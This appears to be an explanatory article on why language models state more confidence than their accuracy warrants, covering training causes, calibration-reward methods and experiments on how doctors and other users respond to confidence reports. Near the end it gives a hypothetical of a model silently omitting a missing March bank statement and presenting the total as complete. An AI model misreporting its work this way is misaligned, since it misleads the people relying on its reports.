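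Starting a new conversation seems to help. Laban and colleagues found that GPT-4o scored 59.1% on four kinds of task when the facts arrived one at a time. Repeating all the facts at the end of the same conversation raised this to 76.6%, but listing them in a new conversation raised it to 90.9%. The earlier wrong answers, which were still in the text of the original conversation, may account for much of the difference. According to The Decoder, the researchers advise users to have the model summarise their requests and then start a new chat with the summary. Checking the summary first could catch any assumptions the model has added. Tack and colleagues gave GPT-5.5 a correct statement of the user's current request at every turn of a database task with two switches, but this only raised accuracy from 65% to 75%, short of the 80% it reached on the complete request.

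Users sometimes keep disagreeing even though the facts haven't changed. If the woman with the swollen calf keeps insisting she has pulled a muscle, the assistant shouldn't lower its confidence to end the argument. Repeating "90%" is unlikely to persuade her, but the assistant can tell her which finding would change its advice, such as a clear scan, and give her the phone number of a nurse who can assess her today.

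## Why do models sound surer than they are, and can training change that?

Developers build a language model in two main stages. In pretraining, the model learns to predict text from a very large collection. In post-training, developers adapt it to follow requests, often through reinforcement learning, in which the model tries many answers and training makes the highly rewarded ones more likely. Pretraining largely explains why models produce false statements, but post-training has more to do with why they are too confident in them.

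### Why pretraining leads to errors

Kalai and colleagues prove that a pretrained model will make errors even if its training text contains none. Anyone could use a model that wrote only true statements to sort true statements from false ones, because it would give the false ones almost no probability. If nothing in the training text makes that sorting possible, the model must sometimes write false statements. Roughly,

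error rate ≥ 2 × misclassification rate,

where the misclassification rate comes from a test with equal numbers of true and false statements. A stranger's birthday follows no pattern, so the model sorts about half of such statements wrongly, and the formula puts its error rate near 100%. The full theorem subtracts two corrections, which are small when there are many possible wrong answers and the model's probabilities are well calibrated.

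The share of facts that appear only once in the training text indicates how common such errors will be. If many facts appeared only once, many others probably never appeared. Kalai and colleagues calculate that if 20% of birthdays appear exactly once, a pretrained model should get at least 20% of birthday questions wrong. In *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations*, Kalai, Nachum and colleagues (2026) contrast such facts with grammar, which causes few errors because the same patterns recur constantly.

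A finished product could still avoid these errors by looking up answers in a fixed, correct database and replying "I don't know" to everything else. Errors alone also don't make a model overconfident. A pretrained model may spread its probability over many dates, which correctly shows its uncertainty to anyone who can read the probabilities.

### Tests that reward guessing

Suppose a model has a 20% chance of naming the right date. If a test gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, guessing earns 0.2 points on average and "I don't know" earns 0. Guessing scores higher on average however small the chance of being right.

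Penalizing errors, as the scoring scheme in the first section does, changes this. If a test deducts *t*/(1 − *t*) points for each wrong answer, answering is worthwhile only when confidence is above *t*. The table shows the average score for answering, compared with 0 for abstaining.

| Confidence needed | Penalty for an error | Answer with a 20% chance | Answer with an 80% chance |
|---|---|---|---|
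| None | 0 | 0.2 | 0.8 |
| 50% | 1 | −0.6 | 0.6 |
| 75% | 3 | −2.2 | 0.2 |
| 90% | 9 | −7.0 | −1.0 |

Few influential tests give credit for "I don't know". Kalai and colleagues examined ten, and nine marked answers only as right or wrong. These nine included SWE-bench, a programming test, and Humanity's Last Exam.

Such marking can favour the worse model. Kalai and colleagues show this by comparing two OpenAI models from 2025 on SimpleQA, a set of short factual questions.

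| Model | Right | Wrong | Abstained |
|---|---|---|---|
| o4-mini | 24% | 75% | 1% |
| gpt-5-thinking-mini | 22% | 26% | 52% |

o4-mini ranks above gpt-5-thinking-mini on accuracy, although it made almost three times as many errors. Deducting just a twentieth of a point for each error would reverse the ranking. But gpt-5-thinking-mini still answered too often, since more than half of its answers were wrong.

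This argument explains why developers who compete on test scores end up with models that guess. It doesn't fully explain false confidence scores, because a model could guess, report 20% confidence and lose no points. Most tests ignore the reported number, so they give developers no reason to correct it. Stating a penalty in the instructions may not be enough. As described earlier, Wang, Zhou and colleagues told ten models the penalty for an error, and the models hardly changed how often they abstained.

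### How post-training affects calibration

*Large Language Models Are Overconfident in Their Own Responses* compares six open models before and after post-training. The researchers gave them multiple-choice questions from 57 subjects and used the probability of each option as its confidence score. Post-training raised average accuracy by 3.7 percentage points but roughly tripled the average expected calibration error (ECE), from 0.06 to 0.19. Formatting the questions as a chat, the way ordinary users ask them, raised the ECE further, to 0.22.

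The damage varied greatly by model. With the chat format, the ECE of Gemma 3 4B rose from 0.06 to 0.42, but that of the much larger Llama 3.1 70B rose only from 0.06 to 0.11, so post-training doesn't have to ruin calibration.

One possible cause of this overconfidence is how developers score answers during training. In some kinds of reinforcement learning, a second model, trained on people's preferences, sets the reward. The paper cites research in which these reward models favoured confident answers regardless of whether the answers were right. If people prefer a confident tone, training on their preferences will teach the model to use one.

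Rewards based only on correctness cause a similar problem. In *Beyond Binary Rewards*, Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025) took a pretrained model with 7 billion parameters and trained it on HotpotQA, a set of questions that require facts from several paragraphs. Each right answer earned 1 and each wrong answer 0. Afterwards the model was right 63% of the time. Its ECE and Brier score were both 0.37, the same as its error rate, as they would be if it gave every answer 100% confidence.

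In MIT EECS's *Teaching AI models to say "I'm not sure"*, Isha Puri says that ordinary reinforcement learning hurts calibration. Expected calibration error did rise, from 0.40 to 0.46, on six question sets other than HotpotQA. On HotpotQA it fell from 0.53 to 0.37, because the model became much more accurate while its confidence was already close to the maximum. After training, the model had no useful way of signalling doubt on HotpotQA or the other sets.

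### More confidence in its own answers

A model's confidence in an answer also depends on who seems to have given it. The same study of six open models showed each model a question with one of the four possible answers, and asked how likely that answer was to be right. In one version the answer appeared as the model's own earlier reply, and in the other it appeared in the user's message.

The paper's headline result is that models are up to 26% more confident in their own answers. The average difference was 16 percentage points when the researchers measured confidence by the probability of the word "true", 18 when they asked for a percentage, and 27 when they asked for a phrase such as "somewhat high". With phrases, the difference reached 46 points for Qwen3 30B but was under 3 for Llama 3.1 70B.

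The researchers chose the answers themselves and labelled them as the model's own, so the bias applies to any text in the assistant's part of the conversation, including answers the model would not have given.

This suggests a simple remedy that requires no retraining. Software can copy the model's answer into a new user message and ask for a confidence score there. Doing so reduced ECE by 10 to 26 percentage points on average, depending on how the researchers asked. But the scores still aren't reliable. As noted in the first section, models' confidence in four mutually exclusive options added up to well over 100% even when the answers came from the user.

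### Hard questions and easy questions

Models are most overconfident on hard questions, and on easy ones they can be underconfident. Psychologists have known about this pattern in people since the 1970s and call it the hard-easy effect. *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models* found the same effect in 11 models from 2024 and 2025. The models' confidence exceeded their accuracy by an average of 9 percentage points across all the tests, but they were underconfident on science trivia and reading comprehension.

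Different tests vary in more than difficulty, so the researchers built LifeEval. A model is given a person's sex and an age they have already reached, guesses their age at death, and states the chance that the guess is within 1, 5, 10 or 20 years. American life tables give the true chance. For a margin of one year, the models' average confidence was 34.2%, while the true chance was 9.6%. For 20 years, average confidence was 80.5% and the true chance was 92.0%. From the narrowest margin to the widest, the true chance rose by 82 percentage points, but average confidence rose by only 46.

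Confidence that responds only weakly to difficulty is enough to produce this effect, without any vanity or wish to please. It will be too high on hard questions and too low on easy ones. In an extreme case, a model that always reports 80% confidence is overconfident on a test where it gets 50% right and underconfident on one where it gets 95% right. Claude Haiku 3 came close to this, since its confidence on LifeEval hardly changed with difficulty. The same effect may partly explain why Claude Sonnet 5.5 looked underconfident on the satellite records described earlier, where it was right 95.9% of the time. A calibration result from an easy test is therefore a poor guide to calibration on harder work.

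Models built for step-by-step reasoning were much better calibrated on LifeEval, with an average ECE of 0.04 compared with 0.15 for the others. This comparison doesn't show that reasoning training itself improved their calibration, because the commercial models also differ in size and in the rest of their training, and a model can work out a life expectancy from statistics it has seen. The result therefore may not conflict with the damage that Damani and colleagues found after reasoning training.

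### Intervals that are too narrow

Some questions need a range of values, such as next year's revenue or a patient's recovery time. In *LLMs are Overconfident*, Epstein, Winnicki and colleagues (2025) asked models to estimate such ranges, in powers of ten, for questions like how many pennies would cover Pennsylvania. Ranges that should have contained the true answer 99% of the time contained it only 65% of the time, on average.

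Asking GPT-4o-mini for more certainty barely changed how often its ranges contained the true value, which was 63% of the time when the researchers asked for 90%, 59% when they asked for 95%, and 64% when they asked for 99%. Epstein and colleagues suggest that a model works from only some of the values its evidence allows. If those values hold 65% of the probability, no range within them can contain the true value much more than 65% of the time. This explanation fits the results but remains a hypothesis, and the researchers tested small commercial models that are now old.

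A statistical method called conformal prediction can widen the ranges afterwards. The procedure is as follows.

1. Collect questions with known answers and have the model give a 99% range for each.
2. Measure how far each true answer falls outside its range, counting it as negative if it falls inside.
3. Sort these distances from smallest to largest. With 500 questions, take the 496th, which is the fifth largest.
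4. Extend both ends of every new range by that distance.

In the experiment, the adjusted ranges contained the true answer about 99% of the time. A score that penalises both misses and unnecessary width also improved by more than half.

The guarantee holds only if new questions come from the same mix as the old ones, so a bank that adjusts its ranges in a calm year can't rely on them in a crisis. The guarantee is also an average over all questions, so ranges for one kind of loan could fail often while 99% of all ranges still contain the answer. And because this version extends every range by the same amount, it doesn't show which estimates are most doubtful. If the fifth-largest distance is six powers of ten, a range from 1,000 to 100,000 becomes one from 0.001 to 100 billion, which almost certainly contains the answer but is too wide to be useful for a decision.

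### A reward for accurate confidence

Damani and colleagues tried to fix the problem in training itself. In their method, reinforcement learning with calibration rewards (RLCR), the model gives an answer and a confidence score *q*, and receives

reward = *z* − (*q* − *z*)²,

where *z* is 1 if the answer is right and 0 if it is wrong. The second term is the penalty used in the Brier score. A right answer at 90% confidence earns 0.99, and a wrong one at 90% costs 0.81. A wrong answer at 20% costs only 0.04.

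If an answer has probability *p* of being right, its average reward works out as

*p*² − (*q* − *p*)².

The best confidence score is therefore *q* = *p*, which gives an average reward of *p*². Since *p*² grows with *p*, the model also does best by choosing the answer most likely to be right. For the guess with a 20% chance of being right, the average reward is 0.04 if the model reports 20% confidence and −0.60 if it reports 100%. Because guessing still has a slightly positive average reward, RLCR doesn't teach a model to abstain. It gives users a confidence score so they can set their own threshold for relying on an answer.

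Some other penalties, such as the commonly used logarithmic penalty, would backfire. The logarithmic penalty also favours accurate probabilities, but it can outweigh the reward for being right. A model that gave an answer with a 50% chance of being right, and reported that chance accurately, would earn 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19 on average. It could do better by giving an answer that was certain to be wrong and reporting 0% confidence, which would earn 0.

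The table shows the results for the 7-billion-parameter model. The separate classifier is a second model of the same size that learns to predict whether the first model's answers are right.

| Training | HotpotQA: accuracy | ECE | AUROC | Six other collections: accuracy | ECE | AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Pretraining only | 39.7% | 0.53 | 0.54 | 53.3% | 0.40 | 0.54 |
| Reward for right answers | 63.0% | 0.37 | 0.50 | 53.9% | 0.46 | 0.50 |
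| The same, plus a separate classifier | 63.0% | 0.07 | 0.66 | 53.9% | 0.24 | 0.58 |
| RLCR | 62.1% | 0.03 | 0.69 | 56.2% | 0.21 | 0.68 |

On the kind of question used in training, RLCR almost eliminated the calibration error with little loss of accuracy. The "up to 90 percent" reduction that MIT EECS advertises comes from this result. On the other collections of questions, RLCR roughly halved the error compared with ordinary reinforcement learning, but the error was still 21 percentage points. A hospital would need to recalibrate such scores on its own questions before using them to apply a 95% threshold.

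### Why the reward may not be enough

RLCR can also correct a model's average confidence without making its confidence better at separating right answers from wrong ones. In *On the Pitfalls of Verbalized Confidence Priors for Calibrating Large Reasoning Models*, Wang, Luo and colleagues (2026) applied RLCR to Qwen3-8B, a small reasoning model. The model's ECE fell during training, but its AUROC didn't rise. Accuracy was 39.1% lower on the harder of two mathematics tests, but average confidence was only 9.7% lower.

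The cause is that reinforcement learning can adjust only the responses a model tries. The three reasoning models in the study gave a confidence below 0.5 in fewer than 5% of their answers, right or wrong. If a model almost never reports a confidence of 0.3, training has few chances to reward it for that report. Wang and colleagues prove that the training signal for each confidence value shrinks proportionally as the model uses that value less often.

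Damani and colleagues started with a model straight from pretraining, which may be why its AUROC did improve. Developers who want to correct an existing chatbot probably face the situation Wang and colleagues describe.

Their remedy, CalibSFT, first teaches the model to use the whole confidence scale. The software samples 50 answers to each question and gives each answer a target confidence halfway between the question's success rate and that answer's result (1 if right, 0 if wrong). If 20 of the 50 are right, the success rate is 0.4, so the right answers get a target of 0.7 and the wrong ones 0.2. Training uses equal numbers of examples for each target value. The model learns confidence from all the answers but reasoning only from the right ones. Wang and colleagues found that adding this stage improved both calibration and discrimination for five reinforcement learning methods, while accuracy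 stayed about the same.

### Practice on several confidence tasks

Steyvers and colleagues trained GPT-4.1-mini with examples instead of rewards. They measured how much the model's repeated answers to a question agreed, looked up how accurate it usually was at that level of agreement, and trained it to state that figure as its confidence. After training, the model could state its confidence while answering only once. On school mathematics problems, its ECE fell from 0.75 to 0.04 and its AUROC rose from 0.53 to 0.76.

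They also trained the model to pick which of two questions it is more likely to answer correctly. The training questions covered academic subjects, mathematics and trivia. The table shows the ECE on three kinds of question not used in training.

| New questions | Before training | Trained to give scores | Trained on both tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medical reasoning | 0.23 | 0.18 | 0.15 |
| Legal reasoning | 0.33 | 0.20 | 0.15 |
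| Common misconceptions | 0.10 | 0.18 | 0.13 |

Training on both tasks helped most in medicine and law, where the AUROC also rose. On common misconceptions, calibration did not improve and may have got worse. Skill at one task did not carry over to the other. A model trained only to compare questions had a calibration error (ECE) of 0.27 on medical reasoning, slightly worse than before training. Steyvers and colleagues conclude that the model learns a separate procedure for each task, though people might expect both to rely on the same estimate of uncertainty.

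The training examples also limit what the model can learn, because their confidence targets reflect how often it repeats an answer. A mistake it makes every time gets the same high target as a fact it knows. Replacing that target with the usual accuracy of answers repeated that often lowers it for both, so the model still can't tell them apart. A clinic would also need to check calibration separately for each specialty, since it varied threefold among the medical specialties described earlier.

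### Matching accuracy or matching the model's internal state

So far, a good confidence report has meant one that matches the model's accuracy. Some researchers instead study faithful calibration, which is how well a model's words match its internal confidence. They usually estimate internal confidence by sampling several answers and measuring how much the answers agree.

If a model names Sydney as the capital of Australia in ten samples out of ten and writes "certainly Sydney", its wording matches its internal state, but the answer is wrong. A model that names Canberra in only four samples out of ten but writes "certainly Canberra" gives the right answer and overstates its confidence. A patient mainly needs to know how often answers worded this way are right, so matching the wording to the internal state helps only to the extent that the internal state reflects accuracy.

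In *Reinforcement Learning with Metacognitive Feedback Elicits Faithful Uncertainty Expression in LLMs*, Liu, Caciularu and colleagues (2026) scored how faithfully models expressed their uncertainty, from 0 to 1, on ten sets of questions. Gemini 3.1 Pro scored 0.70, Gemini 3 Flash 0.66 and GPT-5 0.61, even with prompts designed to help them express doubt.

The researchers then trained small open models to report their confidence more faithfully. During training, the model gives a confidence score for each sentence and predicts how well those scores match its internal confidence. Faithful responses get extra weight if this prediction was also accurate. The method raised faithfulness from 0.60 to 0.84 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.54 to 0.83 for Qwen3-8B, and the gains carried over to subjects outside the training questions. Another model can then turn the scores into phrases suited to the reader.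 But the Llama model's internal confidence matched its accuracy less well than after ordinary reinforcement learning, with a Brier score of 0.26 compared with 0.20 (lower is better). Liu and colleagues acknowledge that the two kinds of calibration can conflict, and that the choice between them depends on the use.

Faithfulness is also hard to measure. *Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) estimated the internal confidence of reasoning models in three ways, and the estimates often differed for the same text. On Humanity's Last Exam, the average confidence estimate for the open model QwQ-32B was 0.82 from hidden states, 0.61 from token probabilities and 0.70 from repeated samples, but only 11% of its final answers were right. These averages cover every step of the reasoning, and a chain of mostly sound steps can still end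 in a wrong answer. Even so, any of the three figures, faithfully reported, would badly mislead someone who took it as the chance that the answer was right.

Gani and colleagues also found that reasoning training alone didn't make models' wording reflect their uncertainty more faithfully. Prompts that had helped ordinary chat models mostly failed with reasoning models. A long explanation full of "wait" and "let me check" is therefore weak evidence that the tone of the final answer matches the model's uncertainty.

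### How well calibrated are the newest models?

Current models err in different directions. In the tests described in the first section, Fable 5 was almost exactly calibrated at high confidence, GPT-5.6-sol was overconfident, and Sonnet 5.5 was underconfident. Fable 5 and GPT-5.6-sol were tested on the same material, so difficulty can't easily explain the gap between them. A leading commercial model can evidently be well calibrated at high confidence, but a buyer can't assume this from a model's age or general ability.

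There is less evidence that the training methods above work on such models, because researchers tested them on small or older ones. RLCR's main results come from one 7-billion-parameter model. A larger model might learn to report its confidence accurately more easily, or it might start with tendencies that are harder to change.

Confidence scores also miss uncertainty that arises during a task. A model may run into an obstacle, such as a missing file, and finish without mentioning it. This matters more as models take on longer tasks.

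Suppose an accountant asks a model to add up a client's expenses for the year, but the statement for March is missing. The model might add the other eleven months correctly and present the sum as the annual total. A 99% confidence score could be right about the addition and still mislead the accountant, who needs to know that March is missing. A firm could instruct the model to list anything it couldn't find or do, then test the instruction by removing a file and checking whether the model reports the gap.

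## Do people make better decisions when a model states its confidence?

A model that reports a missing bank statement helps an accountant only if the accountant reads the note and looks for the statement. The users in the worked example believed every confidence score and applied the right threshold, but real users may overlook a score, misread it or have no better answer to turn to. Experiments with people are needed to measure how often that happens.

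### What readers infer from an explanation

*What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know* (Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues, 2024) tested how well people can judge a model's reliability from its prose. The researchers showed American adults questions with a model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. GPT-3.5 and PaLM 2 had answered multiple-choice questions on academic subjects, and GPT-4o mini had answered trivia questions. The researchers also calculated each model's internal confidence from its token probabilities, but did not show it to the participants.

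The models' internal confidence separated right answers from wrong ones with an AUROC of 0.75 to 0.78. People who read the models' ordinary explanations reached only 0.59 to 0.60, so the explanations didn't convey useful information about which answers were likely to be wrong. On the multiple-choice questions, these readers also generally overestimated the models' accuracy.

A second experiment varied the wording and length of the explanations. People's confidence fell as the wording went from "I am sure" to "I am somewhat sure" to "I am not sure". Longer explanations also made people more confident, but didn't help them tell right answers from wrong ones. GPT-3.5's long explanations had a median of 115 words, compared with about nine for those that gave only the answer and how sure the model was.

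The researchers then kept only the responses in which the wording matched the model's internal confidence. People's estimates for these responses were better calibrated and better separated right answers from wrong ones. But the same people were no more accurate when they had to answer the multiple-choice questions themselves, because they knew too little about the subjects to improve on the model. When they rejected its answer, their own choice was right 33% of the time, and the rejected answer was right 39% of the time.

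Knowing that an answer is doubtful is useful only to someone who can do something about it, such as look it up or ask a specialist.

### "I'm not sure, but…"

In a 2024 experiment, Kim and colleagues gave 404 American online workers eight hard yes-or-no medical questions and let them look things up. Microsoft uses the experiment as an example in its design guidance. One group had no AI. The others saw AI answers, half of them wrong, with links to sources. For two of these groups, half of the answers began with a hedge, either in the first person ("I'm not sure, but…") or impersonal ("There is uncertainty, but…").

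People who saw AI answers without hedges gave the right final answer 63.9% of the time. First-person hedges raised this to 72.8%. Impersonal hedges raised it to 67.9%, but this increase could be due to chance. The group without AI did best, at 74.2%, because the AI's wrong answers misled many people in the other groups.

The researchers chose at random which answers to hedge, so a hedge was no evidence that an answer was wrong. Hedging probably helped because half of the answers were wrong, and almost any extra caution is useful when a model is wrong that often. The experiment shows that hedged wording can change what people do, but it doesn't test calibrated reports of confidence.

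### Numbers, reasoning steps and highlighted words

*Not All Uncertainty Is Equal* (Villavicencio, Pan and Wang, 2026) used a similar design to compare ways of displaying uncertainty. The 192 participants were American graduates without medical jobs. Everyone saw the same eight answers from GPT-4o mini, four of them wrong, and could follow links or search the web. One group saw a single score for the whole answer, another saw a diagram with a score for each reasoning step, and a third saw the less probable words highlighted in red.

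| Display | Agreed with the model | Confidence in own answer (1–5) | Final answer right |
|---|---|---|---|
| No uncertainty shown | 67.4% | 4.25 | 65.7% |
| One score | 65.7% | 4.09 | 61.7% |
| A score for each step | 66.9% | 3.96 | 64.6% |
| Highlighted words | 73.0% | 4.16 | 64.8% |

None of the displays made people significantly more or less accurate. Highlighting made them agree with the model about six percentage points more often, whether the model was right or wrong. The single score and the step scores made people less sure of themselves, which is reasonable because they got more than a third of the questions wrong.

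The scores came from methods that often overstate confidence, as they would in many real products. The experiment is therefore better evidence of what happens when today's easily computed scores are added to a chatbot than of what a well-calibrated score could do.

Better information doesn't guarantee better decisions. In *Hide or Highlight* (Do and Geyer, 2025), 148 IBM employees read biographies written by ChatGPT, then judged whether a statement about the person was correct. Human annotators had already checked every factual claim and found about 43% false. The study used these checks to mark or change the doubtful text.

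| Treatment of the text | Right judgements | Trust in the system (1–5) |
|---|---|---|
| Unmarked | 78% | 3.22 |
| False parts highlighted | 66% | 3.23 |
| True parts highlighted | 78% | 3.31 |
| False parts removed | 86% | 3.87 |
| False parts made vague | 90% | 3.87 |

Someone who rejected every statement with an orange highlight would have been right almost every time. The group that saw those highlights was right only 66% of the time, so many must have ignored or misunderstood them. The difference between this group and the group that saw unmarked text could be due to chance, but removing the false parts or making them vague was clearly better than highlighting them.

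Removing a doubtful passage is a small abstention, and replacing "moved to Paris in 1950" with "moved to another country in the 1950s" is a partial one. Both did well in this test, but it favoured them because readers could judge a statement false just because it was missing from the biography, and the researchers knew exactly which parts to remove. An ordinary hallucination detector would also delete some true statements, and a patient would not know if one of them was a warning about a drug.

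### What does "very likely" mean?

Words are the easiest kind of uncertainty report to read, and small differences in wording have large effects. In *Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), people relied on 4% of answers that began "I'm not sure, maybe it's", 52% of those that began "I'm pretty sure it's" and 80% of those that began "I'm pretty certain it's". These percentages are all multiples of four, which suggests only about 25 judgements per phrase, but the 28-point gap between "sure" and "certain" is still large. Even when a model's choice among these phrases is only a matter of style, it may determine whether the user checks the answer.

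A model may also attach a phrase to answers that are much less reliable than the phrase implies. Duan, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *"very likely" Means "uncertain"?*, compared how people read such phrases with how models use them. For people, they combined earlier psychological studies of 115 phrases, with an average of 336 ratings for each. For models, they collected answers containing such phrases and recorded whether each answer was right. Software then searched for the value *c* of each phrase that best predicted the results, by minimising the average of

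−*z* log *c* − (1 − *z*) log(1 − *c*),

where *z* is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one. If answers with a certain phrase were right 70% of the time, this formula alone would give the phrase a value of 0.7. The table shows some of the values for GPT-4o on science questions.

| Phrase | How people read it | Value fitted to GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Almost certain | 0.92 | 0.68 |
| Very likely | 0.85 | 0.36 |
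| Sure | 0.83 | 0.84 |
| Likely | 0.66 | 0.00 |
| I think | 0.63 | 0.71 |

The fitted values probably aren't accuracy rates. All eleven that the paper lists for GPT-4o are multiples of 1/31 and run from exactly 0 to exactly 1, as they would if a narrower range had been stretched to fill the scale. The zero for "likely" therefore doesn't necessarily mean that every answer with that word was wrong. There was also little data for rare phrases.

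A reader would trust an answer marked "very likely" much more than one marked "I think", but GPT-4o's answers were more often right with "I think". On a set of school mathematics problems, interpreting GPT-4o's phrases as people do gave an AUROC of 0.41 for telling right answers from wrong ones, slightly worse than the 0.5 expected from chance. Using the fitted values instead raised the AUROC to about 0.6.

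GPT-4o is an old model, and the researchers gave it a list of phrases to choose from, so current models may use these words differently. Even so, a simple precaution would be to have software choose the phrase from a calibrated score and print the number beside it, because "very likely (about 85%)" is much harder to misread than "very likely".

### Should a qualified person review everything?

If people misread confidence reports so easily, a hospital might prefer to have a doctor review every answer. The doctor can catch errors that the model reports with high confidence, such as the 23 missed psychiatric emergencies. In the worked example, reviewing everything was also the better choice when errors were extremely expensive. But that result depended on reviewers catching every error, and several trials show that they don't.

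*Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a randomised trial in Pakistan in 2025. All 44 doctors had taken a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. They diagnosed six written cases and could consult ChatGPT's suggestions. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician. For half of the doctors, the researchers had put deliberate errors into three of the six suggestions. These doctors put the right diagnosis first in 76.1% of cases, compared with 90.5% for the others. If the whole difference came from the three faulty cases, accuracy on those was about 29 percentage points lower.

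This tendency to accept a machine's suggestion over contrary evidence is called automation bias, and it predates language models. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI's effects on clinical reasoning, describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues in which 27 radiologists rated 50 mammograms after seeing suggested ratings that they believed came from a new AI product. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right, but only 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, accuracy fell from 79.7% to 19.8%. The researchers made the first ten suggestions correct to build trust and 12 of the next 40 wrong, so these figures don't estimate how often a real product would mislead radiologists.

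Showing the reviewer several possibilities may not help. *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy* (Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues, 2026) tested 101 American radiologists on 20 cases each. Some saw GPT-4's single best diagnosis, some its reasoning, and some a ranked list of five diagnoses, which is a kind of uncertainty report. When the model's first choice was wrong, radiologists with the list gave the same wrong diagnosis in 63% to 80% of cases, depending on whether the explanation was also wrong. The figure was 25% to 31% for those who saw only one diagnosis and 30% for those who saw the reasoning. The model was wrong on only four to seven cases in each format, and not always the same ones, so part of the gap may come from the cases themselves.

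Other doctors rely on AI too little. In *Psychological Factors Influencing Appropriate Reliance on AI-enabled Clinical Decision Support Systems*, dermatologists rejected the AI's wrong advice 86% of the time when their own diagnosis was right, but accepted its correct advice only 10% of the time when their own diagnosis was wrong. A hospital whose doctors responded this way would get little benefit from paying for the AI.

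*An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, a randomised trial with real patients, looked for signs that doctors were copying a chatbot's assessments into their notes. Software couldn't distinguish the notes of doctors who had the chatbot's help from those of doctors who didn't. This is evidence against wholesale copying, but it doesn't show whether the doctors would have caught a serious error.

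How hard an answer is to check may partly explain these differences. *Cognitive reshaping and resurgence of humanness*, a review of AI in medical education, notes that people defer to a system more when its output is harder to verify and when they doubt themselves. In *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026), people adopted the AI's answer 81.8% of the time when they had been least sure of their own, and 35.9% of the time when they had been most sure. Deferring when unsure is sensible if the AI is usually right, but it makes human review weakest on the hard cases, where a second opinion would be most valuable.

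Even an independent expert is an unreliable check on some of those cases. In *Indirect Influences of Artificial Intelligence Advice on Complex Sepsis Treatment Decisions* (2026), doctors working without AI chose the best treatment in only 47.1% of decisions about complex cases of sepsis, a life-threatening reaction to infection. Medical Economics cites a review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of doctors and AI did no better than AI alone. A reviewer can also replace a right answer with a wrong one, and the simple threshold rule doesn't account for that risk.

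### The time a review takes

Reviewing a model's answer carefully can take nearly as long as doing the work without AI. *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports a trial in which 50 doctors worked through written cases. Doctors with a language model took a median of 519 seconds per case, compared with 565 for those with only conventional resources. The estimated saving was 82 seconds, but the 95% confidence interval runs from 195 seconds saved to 31 seconds lost. Access to the model didn't significantly improve the doctors' diagnostic reasoning either, although the model alone scored 16 percentage points higher than the doctors without it.

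At 519 seconds each, reviewing 1,000 such cases would take 144 hours. Reviewing only the 200 doubtful ones, as in the worked example, would take 29 hours. This estimate is a rough guide only for hard clinical questions, because many answers, such as a dose that a pharmacist can look up, are much quicker to check than a full diagnosis.

A hospital under that pressure may say that a doctor reviews everything, while in practice each doctor skims. Realistically, doctors can either give every answer a little attention or give some answers a lot. If a model's stated confidence separates its right answers from its wrong ones well, that is a reason to focus on the less confident ones, provided that someone still checks a random sample of the confident answers.

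### Does a score make reviewers careful or let them stop?

In the experiment by Kim and colleagues, people slowed down or looked elsewhere when an answer included a hedge. The group shown first-person hedges reported searching the web for 34% of the hedged answers, compared with 23% of the unhedged ones. Impersonal hedges raised the average time per question from 1.84 to 2.23 minutes.

The step-by-step scores that Villavicencio and colleagues tested had the reverse effect. People who saw them were less likely to click a link (32%, versus 56% without scores) and less likely to search the web (25% versus 34%). The researchers suggest that the diagram was clear enough for people to judge reliability without other sources. But half of the answers were wrong, and people who saw the scores were no more accurate than anyone else, so they had little reason to think they could stop checking.

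*Enhancing Clinician Trust in AI Diagnostics* treats fewer overrides as success. It reports that a system with confidence scores cut the share of AI diagnoses that clinicians overrode from 87.6% to 33.3%, and to 1.7% when the score was between 90% and 99%. Whether 1.7% is good depends on how many of the diagnoses in that range were wrong. If the scores were calibrated and averaged 95%, five diagnoses in every hundred would be wrong. Clinicians who overrode 1.7 in every hundred would leave 3.3 of those errors in place even if every override was correct.

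Skipping a check can be reasonable, but it is dangerous when people are reassured by a poor guide to accuracy, such as a citation. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), help from a language model raised the accuracy of 46 doctors from 70.8% to 82.6%. When the model's advice came with a supporting citation, doctors who had been wrong accepted correct advice 77% of the time, compared with 34% without one. But doctors who had been right resisted wrong advice only 35% of the time when it had a citation, compared with 92% when it didn't. The citations may not explain the whole effect, because the answers that had them may have differed in other ways. Still, the result casts doubt on whether sources can replace confidence reports, since readers may take a link as proof without following it.

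*What's the Difference?* (2026), an experiment in which people diagnosed themselves with AI symptom checkers, found that their decisions depended on whether the AI agreed with their first guess, not on whether it was accurate. People held more firmly to wrong guesses when the AI confirmed them and gave up right ones when it contradicted them.

Explaining a model's uncertainty may add little. In *Enhancing Understanding of Language Models with Varied Explanations* (2026), people were slightly less confident in their decisions when the AI's certainty was low (about 5.6 on a seven-point scale) than when it was high (5.9). Explaining the AI's uncertainty changed neither their confidence nor how much they said they relied on the AI.

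Most of these experiments lasted one session, and none of them involved financial professionals. A trainee who works with confidence scores for years might learn when to distrust them, or might never learn to judge a case alone. *Exploring the risks of over-reliance on AI in diagnostic pathology* encourages using confidence measurements, but notes that finding out how they affect trainees would take a dedicated long-term study.

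### What too much hedging costs

A model could avoid overconfidence by hedging everything, but hedges make people less accurate when the answer is right. In an exploratory analysis, Kim and colleagues found that an impersonal hedge lowered people's accuracy from 94.8% to 83.1% when the AI was right and raised it from 32.8% to 48.0% when the AI was wrong. The loss is 11.7 points and the gain is 15.2, so if both kinds of mistake are equally bad, an impersonal hedge is worthwhile only when the answer has more than a 43% chance of being wrong (11.7 / (11.7 + 15.2) = 0.43). With first-person hedges, accuracy fell by 3.0 points on right answers and rose by 8.4 on wrong ones, which puts the break-even point at 26%.

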